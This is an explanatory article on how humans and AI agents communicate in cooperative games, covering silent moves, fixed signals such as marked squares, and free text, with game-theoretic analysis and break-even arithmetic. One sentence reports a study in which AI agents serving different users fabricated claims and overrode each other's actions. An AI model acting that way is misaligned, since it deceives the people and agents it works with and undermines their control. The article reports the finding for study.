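# How humans and AI agents communicate in cooperative games: actions only, fixed signals, or open speech about private information

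## Games with private information and the ways players can communicate

In a cooperative game, two or more players work towards a result that is good for all of them. Researchers use such games to study how people interact with autonomous agents, which are computer programs that choose their own moves. Players often hold private information, meaning something relevant to the game that the others do not know, and the game's designer decides how they may share it. The communication channel is the set of messages players may send each other, together with the rules on when they may send them and any penalty for doing so. Some designers allow no messages, some allow a short list of signals, and some let players write whatever they like. Most of the "speech" in this research is typed text.

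Gnomes at Night, a board game for children of six and up, is a simple example. The board stands upright between two players, and each side shows a maze with its own walls. Magnets join two gnomes through the board, so when one player moves their gnome, the other follows. Only one player moves at a time. Players may not push a gnome through a wall on their own side, but if their partner's side has an opening at the same spot, the partner can pull it through. Each side also has six treasures that the other side lacks, so for any treasure card only one player can see where the gnomes have to go. According to the University of Waterloo's sheet of playing tips, *Gnomes at Night*, players work together by talking and gesturing until a sand timer runs out.

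*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) turned the game into a computer testbed. The maze became a nine-by-nine grid, and the two gnomes became one token. Players take turns moving the token one step or leaving it in place. Each of the five rounds has a new treasure that only one player can see. The human sees it in rounds one, three and five, and the partner sees it in rounds two and four. The players can type messages to each other.

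Chen and other colleagues later made two versions that changed the task as well as the channel. In *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed all messages and gave the treasure's position to only one player, the seeker, who may take several steps before handing the token to the helper. In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) let both players see the treasure and take several steps in a row, and had them communicate by marking squares on the board. Differences in success rates across the three versions therefore can't be attributed solely to whether players used silence, marks or sentences, because the tasks also differ, and hiding the treasure from one player is a large difference.

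### The shared-control game

Chen, Fried and Topcu call the general form of the maze game a shared-control game. They define it as

$$\Gamma = (S, s_{init}, s_{final}, A^E, A^H, T^E, T^H)$$

$S$ is a finite set of states, which in the maze are the 81 squares where the token can be. The token starts at $s_{init}$ and has to reach $s_{final}$. $E$ stands for the agent and $H$ for the human, and $A^E$ and $A^H$ are the actions available to each: right, up, left, down, or no move. The difficulty comes from the last two items, the private transition functions $T^E$ and $T^H$. $T^E(s,a)$ is the square where the token lands when the agent takes action $a$ from square $s$. It is undefined where a wall blocks the agent.

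The player in control sees the token's square, chooses an action, and moves the token to the square given by their own transition function. Control then passes to the other player, and the game ends when the token reaches the goal. The definition assumes that at least one finite route to the goal exists, though it may need moves from both players. A common reward function $R(s,a)$ gives both players the same reward after every action. In the maze, they gain reward for reaching a treasure and lose it for hitting walls or taking too many steps.

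Each player in the maze knows only their own transition function. Both can see exactly where the token is, but neither knows what the partner can do from there. This kind of private information is unusual. In a card game, for example, players do not know the full state of play because some cards are face down.

The distinction affects how much talk can settle. In a maze game for pairs of AI agents described in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), each agent gets a map of the same maze with some squares hidden, and the two maps together hold enough to solve it. Once those agents have pooled what they know, they have one map. Two players of Gnomes at Night who described every wall to each other would have two maps, both correct, and would still have to settle who makes which move. (The label "shared-control" also has a second use. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) the human and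 the model each have an avatar of their own, and on every turn the model either moves its avatar or gives the move to the human. In the Gnomes at Night studies there is a single token.)

Messages enter the definition through the players' policies. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, and Chen, Fried and Topcu write player $i$'s policy as

$$\pi^i : S \times M \to A^i \times M$$

$M$ is the set of possible messages. The policy maps the current square and the partner's last message to an action and a message. The agent must find the policy $\pi^E$ that earns the highest total reward with a human whose policy, $\pi^H$, it takes as given.

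The formula does not specify what $M$ contains, which could be four arrows or all of written English. In the "mute version", the messages stay unspecified on every turn, so the mute game is a special case of the talking game. This makes it natural to compare an agent that talks with a mute agent that plans in the same way but neither sends nor reads messages.

Players can still inform each other when the message slot is empty, because each sees what the other does with the token. To use this information, an agent needs a policy that considers a record of the partner's moves, not just the current square. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore give their helper a policy with two inputs, the current square and the sequence of moves the seeker has just made, which takes the place of the message. The agent of Chen, Zhao and colleagues takes in the state of the game, the partner's past moves, and the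 squares the partner has marked.

### What a player may know, and three ways to pass it on

These games have three kinds of private information. A goal is where the token has to go. A constraint is something a player cannot do, such as cross a wall. A plan is what a player intends to do or wants the partner to do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on cooperation among people and machines, also counts a player's intentions as private information.

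The treasure and the walls stay fixed for the whole round, but a plan exists only once a player has formed it, and the next move may overturn it. A request to go left, for example, may be out of date one turn later. The maze studies use the word "intent" only for a player's request about what the partner should do next, not for a forecast of the player's own moves.

The channels also come in three kinds. In an action-only channel, a player can learn only from the partner's game actions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that a player can learn from an action's effect on the game and also by considering why the partner chose it. Every signalling move is also a game move, so signalling can use up steps or worsen a player's position.

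Fixed signals are messages from a short list set in advance, such as hints, marked squares or stock phrases. One example, mentioned by Dafoe and colleagues, is scuba divers' hand signs, a small vocabulary in which each sign has one precise meaning. A fixed list reduces ambiguity, but players can't use it to express anything its designer did not foresee. Free text means messages typed in ordinary language. A player can raise any subject, but the partner has to work out what the sentence means.

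In the maze, each kind of information can travel through each channel:

| | Action-only | Fixed signals | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** (the treasure is at the bottom left) | Move the token down or left at every chance | Mark the corner square | "The treasure is in the bottom left corner." |
| **Constraint** (walls close the player in) | Run the token along the edge of the closed room, again and again | Mark the squares round the room | "I cannot, there is a wall in that direction." |
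| **Plan** (the partner should go left) | Add a detour whose pattern stands for "left" | Mark the next square to the left | "Can you move left by one step?" |

Some of the nine work better than others. A player's direction of travel is weak evidence of where the treasure is, since players in a maze must often walk away from the goal to get round a wall. A mark on the corner square could mean "the treasure is here" or "go here next", and the partner has to know which. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the detour in the bottom row. A seeker who needs no help would take the shortest path, so the helper treats any extra moves as a signal.

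One of their mazes also shows why a helper may need to know more than the goal. The token starts at the top left and the treasure is at the bottom left, but the seeker's walls form a T-shaped enclosure around the start. The helper has to move the token right at one particular square to free the seeker. A helper who knew where the treasure was but not where the seeker's walls were would have more reason to move down.

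The form of a message and its content can vary independently. The middle row of the table shows one content in three forms. One form carried two different contents when 18 students played the version with marked squares. The designers meant a mark as a request for the partner to visit that square, but some of the students marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped. The agent's planner gives a bonus for landing on marked squares whatever the reason for the mark, so under that rule these marks would also have counted as requests to visit.

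An agent can also accept free text while its planner receives something close to a list of fixed signals. The agent that Chen, Fried and Topcu built accepts any sentence, but its language software sorts each one into one of nine categories, called flags, and passes only the flag to the planner. In one example they gave the software to learn from, the message is "Right and then down. First move should be right." and the correct flag is "right", so the second half of the plan never reaches the planner.

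A talking agent differs from a mute one in form, because it uses sentences, and in content, because the players can now exchange requests, refusals and questions. This complicates any comparison between the two. If the talking pair does better, the sentences may have helped, or nine buttons conveying the same content might have worked as well. Only a third condition, with the same content in another form, could separate these explanations.

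### Common payoff, conventions and cheap talk

In a common-payoff game, such as Gnomes at Night, both players receive the same reward. Neither can gain by misleading the other, so a player who doubts a message only has to consider whether the partner is mistaken or unclear. In a mixed-motive game, rewards differ and the players' interests partly align and partly conflict, so a player can gain by deceiving the other.

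A convention is a shared understanding that gives a move or signal a meaning beyond its literal content. A detour in the maze, for example, is literally just a token moving away and coming back, and it works as a request only if both players understand it as one. Conventions can arise from agreement, habit or learning, and many were never designed. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of which side of the road to drive on, which in some places was a custom before it was a law. Bard and colleagues add that a convention also gives meaning to silence. If a player always signals when blocked, the partner can infer from silence that the way is clear.

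Cheap talk means messages that use up no resources, bind nobody and do not change the payoffs. The typed messages in the maze come close, since they use no turns or points, although typing takes time. A detour is not cheap talk, because it takes extra steps.

Talk of this kind can still change what people do. In the Stag Hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players who both choose stag get 1 each, a player who chooses stag alone loses 1.2, and a player who chooses hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Stag is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is at least 55 per cent likely to choose it too. If one player announces "stag" and the other believes it, the other will choose stag, and the first player's best choice is then stag as well.

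Talk can still fail when players share a common payoff. Suppose one player sends random messages and the other ignores them. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore a meaningful message and the sender's random messages contain no information. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Bard and colleagues cite it as a trap for agents that have to learn to communicate from scratch.

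### What other games let players say

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees every hand except their own. The only explicit messages are hints about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. Each hint takes a turn and uses one of a limited number of tokens, so the game doesn't allow cheap talk.

Overcooked is a video game about a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a research version in which players put onions in a pot and serve the soup, and each soup earns every player 20 points. Players have six actions (four directions, "interact" and doing nothing), none of which sends a message. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so the private information is mostly about their plans, such as who will fetch the next onion and who will fetch the dish.

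Other researchers have added communication channels to Overcooked. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a display that shows the human the AI cook's predicted path as a trail of arrows and icons. The arrows look much like the marked squares of the maze, but they only forecast the AI's own moves and don't convey a request to the human. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023), one of the few cases with actual speech, the human can talk to the AI cook during play or pause the game to type to it.

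In a matrix game, each player picks one of a few options, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. When the same players repeat the game many times, each can respond to the other's earlier choices, but they can't exchange messages unless experimenters add a way to do so. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) reports a study in which 66 people played three such repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one another and with a program called S#. The researchers allowed cheap talk in only one of two conditions. Because the players' payoffs in these games can differ, a message may be a bluff.

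The same is true of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory. Each power needs allies to get far, but may later betray them. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three sets of rules. In Press games players can negotiate privately, in Public Press games everyone sees every message, and in No Press games players may not send messages. Programs that play Diplomacy can also use a symbolic language of fixed signals, which has 14 levels. A program at level 0 cannot send anything, while one at level 20 can propose peace, alliances and particular orders.

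Even No Press players can communicate through their orders, which all become public at the same moment. A player can propose an alliance by supporting another power's army, or suggest a draw by sending units towards Switzerland. Some rules also accept orders that are impossible to carry out, and players use these as messages. For example, Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to support an attack from Paris on London, even though that army is too far away to help. France can read the order as a suggestion to attack England.

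## Whether a wider channel can make a team worse

Players who aren't allowed to send messages make an effort to communicate anyway, for example by submitting impossible orders in Diplomacy. One might therefore expect a wider channel to help a team, or at least not to hurt it.

A small game is enough to examine this. Four arms, each three cells long, meet at the centre of a maze, and a treasure lies at the end of one arm. The human knows which arm it is, but only the agent moves, starting at the centre. Without help, the agent has to try the arms one by one. It takes 3 steps if its first choice is right, 9 if its second is (three out, three back and three out again), 15 if its third is, and 21 if its fourth is. These four cases are equally likely, so the average is 12 steps. If the human sends a message naming the arm and the agent reads it correctly, the agent takes 3 steps.

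There is a short argument that adding messages can never hurt. Whatever two players can do without messages they can also do with them, by sending nothing or by ignoring what arrives. So if $\Pi_0$ is the set of joint plans open to a mute pair, $\Pi_1$ the set open to a talking pair, and $V(\pi)$ the reward a pair can expect from plan $\pi$, then

$$\Pi_0 \subseteq \Pi_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} V(\pi)$$

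The mathematics is sound, but it only compares best plans. Predicting how an actual pair will perform requires assuming that both players receive the same payoff, that sending messages doesn't reduce it, that both follow the best joint plan, and that both interpret messages the same way. The new channel must also include every signal available in the old one, so the argument doesn't apply when a designer replaces a pointing gesture with a chat box.

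### Planning with free messages and with priced ones

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, set out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013). With two agents, $S$ is the set of states, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the agents' actions, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends on what both agents do. $R$ is a single team reward. After every step, each agent receives its own observation from $\Omega_1$ or $\Omega_2$, with probabilities given by $O$, and the game lasts $T$ steps. Each agent chooses its actions based on the history of its own observations. In the four-arm game, the state consists of the agent's cell and the treasure's arm, and only the human observes the arm. A maze with private walls also fits the model if the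 state includes the walls.

The planner must decide whether some pair of policies can earn an expected total of at least $K$. For a single agent that sees the whole state, this problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a single agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, which probably puts it beyond polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

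The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous floor. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if both agents have the same square and name different tiles. To guarantee that they never lose a point, both agents must follow one consistent pattern for the entire floor, and finding out whether such a pattern exists is very hard. The difficulty arises because the agents can't tell each other their squares. If they could, they would only need two tiles that fit together.

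Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, work out what happens when agents can do this. They prove something stronger than the argument about ignoring messages: if talk is free, a team can do no better than to share every observation at every step. Let $\pi_\Sigma$ be the policy of sending everything and $\pi_A$ the best way of acting on it. Then for any other messages $\pi'_\Sigma$ and actions $\pi'_A$,

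$$V^T(\pi_A, \pi_\Sigma) \;\geq\; V^T(\pi'_A, \pi'_\Sigma)$$

Suppose a team that keeps quiet, or even lies, earns $K$. A team that shares everything can also earn $K$, because its members can work out what each member of the first team would have known at any moment and act only on that. Any better use of the extra information is a gain. The proof assumes that the agents share one reward, that they all know the same model of the game (and know that they all know it), and that every message arrives instantly and without error.

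Free talk also makes the planning easier. This table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results, with the complexity class for which each problem is complete. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, though perhaps slow to find.)

| | Every agent sees the whole state | The agents' observations together reveal it | Some of it stays hidden even from the team as a whole | Nobody observes anything |
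|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| **Messages that may cost something** | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| **Free messages** | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

With free messages, the difficulty in the two middle columns drops to that of planning for one agent, because the team can act as one agent with everybody's observations. This requires messages that can carry a whole observation. Four arrows are enough to indicate any of the four arms, but they could not describe a wall layout.

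*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) adds to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet of messages, a penalty for sending each one, and a null message with no penalty. Agents can always send the null message, so the basic argument still holds, and the best plan with the channel is at least as good as the best plan without it. But the advice to share everything no longer holds, because a planner has to work out when a message is worth its penalty. In the worst case this is as hard as planning without messages, since the penalty may be so high that nobody should ever talk.

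Goldman and Zilberstein prove that agents can do no better than to send their latest observation when every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount and the observations together reveal the state. If some messages carry a smaller penalty, two robots trying to meet on a grid might instead send one coordinate rather than two, or only their distance from a landmark they both know. Goldman and Zilberstein also show, under similar conditions, how to rewrite a game with messages as a game without any, which means that in theory a message and a signalling move differ only in their penalties. The rewritten game adds one bit to the state to switch between moving and talking, and in talking mode an agent's "move" is a report of what it has seen.

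These theorems cover goals and constraints but not plans. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude messages that commit the sender to something or instruct the receiver, and the maze studies call such an instruction an intent. These messages would add little in the models, which assume that someone works out both players' policies before the game begins. The same assumption explains why, in the first column of the table, messages make no difference to players who both see everything. Two people in the Overcooked kitchen also see everything, but nobody has given them a joint policy, so they may well want to say who will fetch the next onion.

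### The premises when one player is human

Even a message that a person ignores takes time, because they have to read it first. Communication between machines takes time too. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots that could be pushing a box during the time they spend communicating. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) models this in a Dec-POMDP where each message takes time that the agent could have spent on physical action, and arrives one step late.

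Some of the most direct evidence with people comes from *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), in which people worked with a language-model agent on a real-time task in a shared workspace. The group with no communication performed better than the groups that could communicate. The researchers believe that complex exchanges in language distracted people from the task, but they did not isolate this effect. Participants' comments also suggest that they adjusted more to the agent's actions than to its messages. When players can see each other's work, a message may tell them little they couldn't already see.

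Communication can make a team worse even when it takes up no human attention. In *COOP²* (2026), teams of three GPT-5.4 agents scored 809.0 when they did not communicate and 266.8 under a centralised communication structure. The teams had limited time, and interruptions could reduce the number of steps they completed.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that as the task got harder, all-human teams talked slightly more while human-AI teams talked less, and it suggests that this drop in talk may have contributed to lower performance. This is a correlation, though, and people may talk less because they are struggling. *CollabSim* (2026) reports an experiment that narrowed the channel itself, but only between AI agents. The agents cooperated less and did not reliably keep the messages that mattered most for understanding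 each other.

The premise of common payoffs is more reliable, because the rules of the game can guarantee it. Still, a person may care about things other than the score. Only the human has to make the effort of typing, so they may stay silent even when a message would help the team. Other problems arise when interests diverge further. Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied teams of AI agents in which each agent served a different user, and found agents fabricating claims and overriding one another's actions. But teams without a channel collapsed completely in two of the four environments, and even teams with one did clearly worse than a single agent serving every user.

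A human partner does most damage to the premise that both players follow the best joint plan. For one thing, the complexity results mean that in games of any size nobody can expect to compute it. Pynadath and Tambe derive an exact test for whether an agent should send one particular message, and even that takes time exponential in the length of the game. Designers therefore use rules of thumb. In a system called STEAM, an agent that sees that the team has reached its goal tells the others if

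$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the team will otherwise fall out of step, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of that, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. The rule looks sensible, but Pynadath and Tambe found that it leads to unnecessary messages across a significant range of settings.

Even a designer who had the best joint plan could not make a human follow it. In the maze game of Chen and colleagues, the designer chooses only the agent's policy and has to take the human's as given. The agent can't protect the team just by ignoring messages, because the human behaves differently once there is a chat box. Suppose that the human in the four-arm game can also point to the correct arm, which takes two steps. Without a chat box, the human will point, and the team will finish in 5 steps, including the pointing. With one, the human may type "left" and not bother to point.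 If the agent ignores the text, the team is back to 12 steps, 7 more than with the narrower channel. Ignoring messages restores the old result only if both players go back to the plan they used without chat.

AI agents also fail to limit their communication to when it helps. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes teams in which every agent could message any other. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway. With messaging, teams of the two stronger models performed about the same as without it, while teams of the weakest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. In *CooperBench* (2026), communication substantially reduced merge conflicts between coding agents but did not raise their success rate.

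The remaining premise is that both players read messages the same way. Dafoe and colleagues point out that even two players with identical interests and unlimited bandwidth need common ground, which is background knowledge that both have and assume the other has. Without common ground, all signals are meaningless. More complex messages require more of it, so free text requires more than four arrows do.

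*The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) describes teams whose members share a goal but hold private information and use private codes on a narrow channel. Designing the codes jointly raised team accuracy by 18 to 39 percentage points. The set-up can vary the message rules without changing the members' underlying abilities.

Success doesn't prove that two players understand each other, either. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) shows that two agents can learn to coordinate while interpreting their messages differently. In those experiments, shared interpretations were assured only when there were at least three agents and each had to expect to interact with any of the others, a condition that a team of one human and one agent doesn't meet. If the human types "up" to mean that the treasure is at the top, and the agent takes it to mean "move up now", both readings work in a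 straight corridor, and the difference appears only at the first bend.

### The break-even point

Suppose now that the agent in the four-arm game misreads one sentence in four. (The language software in Chen and colleagues' maze agent picked the right flag about 74 per cent of the time in a test.) After a misreading, the agent walks three steps down a wrong arm and three back, and then searches the other three arms blindly, which takes 9 more steps on average, or 15 in all. If the agent can't ask a second question, the average is

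$$0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 15 = 6$$

This takes half as many steps as a blind search, but one more than pointing. A pair with both options would do best to point, but a human who doesn't know how often the agent misreads has no reason to prefer pointing.

More generally, if the agent reads a sentence correctly with probability $p$ and the sentence costs the team $c$ steps, the average is

$$c + 3p + 15(1-p) = 15 - 12p + c$$

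A sentence that takes no steps beats silence whenever $p$ is above one quarter, the accuracy of a random guess. To beat the pointing move's 5 steps, $p$ has to be above $(10 + c)/12$. This threshold rises with the number of steps the sentence takes, from about 83 per cent for no steps to 92 per cent for one. If the sentence takes two steps, even perfect reading only produces a tie. These figures assume that the agent never misreads the pointing move. If it sometimes does, a sentence that takes no steps matches pointing even when the agent reads it correctly 17 percentage points less often.

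Reading a message can also give worse results than chance. When two people sit on opposite sides of the upright Gnomes at Night board, each player's left is the other's right. If the treasure is in the left or right arm and neither player allows for this, the message sends the walker the wrong way, and the search averages 15 steps, 3 more than with no message. Ignoring the message would be better, and reversing it better still, but a walker who doesn't know about the mix-up has no reason to do either.

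If the agent repeats the name of the arm and the human corrects any mistake, the walk always takes 3 steps, plus the time spent on the exchange. This is better than the unchecked sentence if the exchange takes less time than 3 steps, and better than pointing if it takes less time than 2.

Which channel does better also depends on the step limit used to define success. Pointing always succeeds with a limit of five steps and always fails with a limit of four, while the unchecked sentence succeeds 75 per cent of the time with either limit.

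With $n$ arms of length $L$, a blind search takes $nL$ steps on average. If pointing costs $d$ steps, the accuracy at which a sentence breaks even with it is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{d - c}{nL}$$

The team can thus tolerate an error rate equal to the number of steps saved by not pointing, divided by the length of a blind search. In a larger maze, a misreading wastes more steps, while the saving stays the same. With four arms of ten cells each, a blind search averages 40 steps, so the agent has to read a free sentence correctly 95 per cent of the time to match a two-step pointing move.

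## Signalling through moves alone

The pointing move in the four-arm game helped only because the agent knew it was a pointing move. In most games, a partner sees only a token moving. A step to the left might be the shortest way to the treasure, a way round a wall, or a request for help, and the partner has to work out which.

### Reading a goal from ordinary play

Players who aren't trying to communicate still give information away, because they usually avoid wasting steps. An observer can compare the path so far with the shortest path to each possible goal, and discount the goals that would make the path wasteful. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses a formula for this from the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues:

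$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi_{S \to Q}) - C(\xi^*_{Q \to G})\right)}{\exp\left(-C(\xi^*_{S \to G})\right)}$$

$S$ is the start, $Q$ the current position and $G$ a possible goal. $\xi$ is a path and $C$ is its length, and the star marks the shortest path between two points. The expression equals 1 if the player's path so far is part of a shortest path to $G$, and each wasted step divides it by $e$ (about 2.7). If several goals were equally likely at the start, each goal's probability is its value divided by the sum of all the values.

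Suppose the treasure is four squares above the token and either two squares to the left or two to the right. Both places are six steps away. If the player first steps left, reaching the right-hand place would take eight steps in all, two more than necessary. The value of the right-hand place falls to $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and the probability that the treasure is on the left rises to 1/1.14, about 88 per cent. After a second step left, it is 98 per cent.

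The observer can do this calculation only if they know which paths are short for the player. In Gnomes at Night, the partner can't see the player's walls, so a first step to the left may just mean there is a wall on the right. Chen and colleagues study a version of this maze game without messages, which is the main example below. They contrast it with plan recognition, the study of how programs infer plans from actions, where the observer sees the whole environment.

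### Moves chosen to be easy to read

A player can also choose moves with the observer in mind. Robotics researchers call motion predictable if someone who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly from the first part of the motion (*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 2025). Short, efficient paths are predictable. Legible paths are often exaggerated, so a robot arm reaching for the cup on the left might swing further left than it needs to.

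Dragan and colleagues' score for legibility is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\sum_t P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q_t})\, f(t)}{\sum_t f(t)}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger for earlier moments, because recognising the goal only at the last step is of little use to the observer. A player heading for the left-hand place in the example can go left first or up first. Both routes take six steps, but going up first leaves the observer only 50 per cent sure of the goal for four of them. With weights running from six for the first step down to one for the last, going left first scores 0.95 and going up first scores 0.56. The more legible route adds no steps here, but legibility often requires a longer path, so Dragan and colleagues add a penalty for length to limit the exaggeration.

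An observer who expects roughly efficient movement can read legible motion without learning a code. Some evidence suggests that legible motion helps people work with robots. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving using Linear or Slow* (2020) describes an earlier study in which people and a robot collaborated more fluidly when the robot's motion was legible than when it was predictable. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), a person and a robot carry an object together. The robot's controller penalizes uncertainty about which route the pair will take, so it weighs moves that reduce this uncertainty against moves that just get the object there.

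People respond to what a robot's motion conveys as well as how clearly it conveys it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports two experiments, each with 45 people, on passing a robot in a hallway. People walked more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination. Knowing the destination is of little use to someone trying to get past a robot, just as knowing the treasure's position may be of little use to the helper in the maze. In the second experiment, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

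Motion can also show what a robot has understood. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help a person reach a goal only the person knows. The robot moves in a way that reveals its current guess about the goal, so the person can see whether it is right. This would suit the maze helper too, but the two maze players can't see the same obstacles, whereas people and robots in the same room generally can.

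### When people take a move for a message

In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how people decide that a movement is a message. Participants watched videos of a moving point, which they were told represented a person walking, and judged whether the person was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative they thought it was, with a correlation of 0.80 (0.87 in a replication). Repeating a movement also raised the ratings.

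The researchers explain this as goal inference in reverse. The viewer asks whether any ordinary goal would account for the movement:

$$p(W \mid a) \propto \sum_{g \in G} p(a \mid g)\, p(g \mid W)\, p(W)$$

$W$ stands for the person acting on the physical world, $a$ for the observed actions and $g$ for each goal the person might have. If no goal makes the actions likely, the total is small, and the viewer concludes that the person is communicating. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings, though people took paths that went out and straight back as messages more readily than the model did.

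In another experiment, the researchers added borders that gave the same movements a physical explanation, and the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. This is a problem in Gnomes at Night, because the walls that would explain a player's detour are on the side the partner can't see. The partner may mistake an ordinary detour for a signal, or the reverse. Repetition should make either mistake less likely, since going back and forth between the same two squares doesn't get a player round a wall.

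A partner who recognises a message still has to interpret it. In the Tacit Communication Game, two people each have a goal square on a grid. The sender knows both goals, while the receiver knows only the sender's. The sender moves first, and the path has to end at the sender's goal while somehow showing the receiver's. If the receiver then goes to the right square, both players get ten points minus the number of steps the sender took. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, had two groups, of 58 and 62 people, play 120 rounds in pairs. Nobody gave them a code. They mostly used three kinds of path:

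| How the sender showed the receiver's goal | Share of messages (group 1, group 2) | Receiver found the goal (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A side trip to the square before going on | 64%, 55% | 87%, 88% |
| A zigzag between the square and the next one | 21%, 27% | 63%, 76% |
| Simply passing through the square | 15%, 18% | 42%, 29% |

The success rates overstate the advantage of side trips, because senders mostly made them when the receiver's goal lay off the direct route, and those rounds were easier anyway. Still, passing through the goal unsurprisingly did badly, since it gives the receiver almost no reason to single out that square. The game's design also shows how hard it is to block other ways of signalling. Senders could have shown the goal by pausing on it, so the researchers replayed every path with steps of equal duration.

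Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, then replaced the human senders with programs. Forty people played 30 rounds with each of four simulated senders. The best of them planned around a receiver who reasons as follows: "The sender could have got to her own goal by a shorter path, so the squares that aren't on any shorter path are the ones that might be mine." In symbols, the receiver's candidates are

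$$G' = U(m) \setminus \bigcup U(m_{sim})$$

where $U(m)$ is the set of squares on the path the receiver saw, and the second term collects the squares on all the shorter paths the receiver can think of. This sender took a slightly longer path than necessary so that the receiver's subtraction would leave the right square. People found their goal 78 per cent of the time with it.

Another program didn't model the receiver's reasoning. It assumed that people expect a token to keep going straight and to head for the sender's goal, so it made surprising moves to draw attention to the receiver's goal. With this program, people found the goal 67 per cent of the time. Both programs did significantly better than the other two, one of which took the shortest path through both goals. The researchers consider the top two comparable, but their data don't establish this. They report only that the difference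 wasn't significant at the 0.001 level, a much stricter threshold than usual, and their Bayesian analysis found a 39 per cent probability that the two were equally accurate.

People can therefore understand a program's moves reasonably well without being taught a code, at least when the message is a place on the board and they get feedback after every round. The human was the receiver here, whereas in Chen and colleagues' maze game the agent is the receiver and has to learn what the moves mean.

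### A code made of detours

A sender can show a square by visiting it, but a seeker in the maze can't demonstrate what it needs from the helper. It needs the helper to do something the seeker can't do, such as move up through a wall. The helper therefore needs to know what the seeker's extra moves stand for.

The seeker in Chen and colleagues' experiment is itself a program. It plans a route to the treasure with a version of A*, a standard method for finding short paths, which is allowed to cross the seeker's own walls at a price. It ranks the squares it might go through by

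$$f = c + v \cdot c_v + d$$

where $c$ is the number of steps to the square, $v$ the number of the seeker's walls on the way, $c_v$ the penalty for each wall, and $d$ the horizontal plus vertical distance left to the treasure. The seeker follows the planned route until it comes to a wall, adds some moves that stand for the action it wants, and hands over the token.

One example of a code in the paper is repeating an up-and-down motion three times to ask for a move up. Suppose the seeker starts its turn at square A and moves right twice, to square C, where a wall stops it from going up. It then steps down and back up three times. The helper sees eight moves:

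right, right, down, up, down, up, down, up

The helper maps the squares the seeker visited (A, B, C and the one below C). It finds the shortest route from A to C on this map, which is "right, right", and removes it from the sequence. It treats the remaining moves, "down, up, down, up, down, up", as the signal. If it has learned that this signal means "up", it moves the token up through the wall.

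Restricting the map to visited squares lets the helper handle walls it can't see. If the seeker goes up two squares, right two and down two to get round an obstacle, there is no shorter route through the squares it visited, so the helper removes the entire path and finds no signal. If the seeker walked into a dead end and came back, the helper would mistake the detour for a signal, because those moves would be left over. But a seeker that knows all its own walls when it plans has no reason to enter a dead end.

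The seeker may also insert a signal in the middle of a walk. The helper then removes the moves that match the shortest route and reads the remaining moves, which may be in several pieces, as the signal. If the token ends where it started, the shortest route has no moves, so the whole sequence counts as signal.

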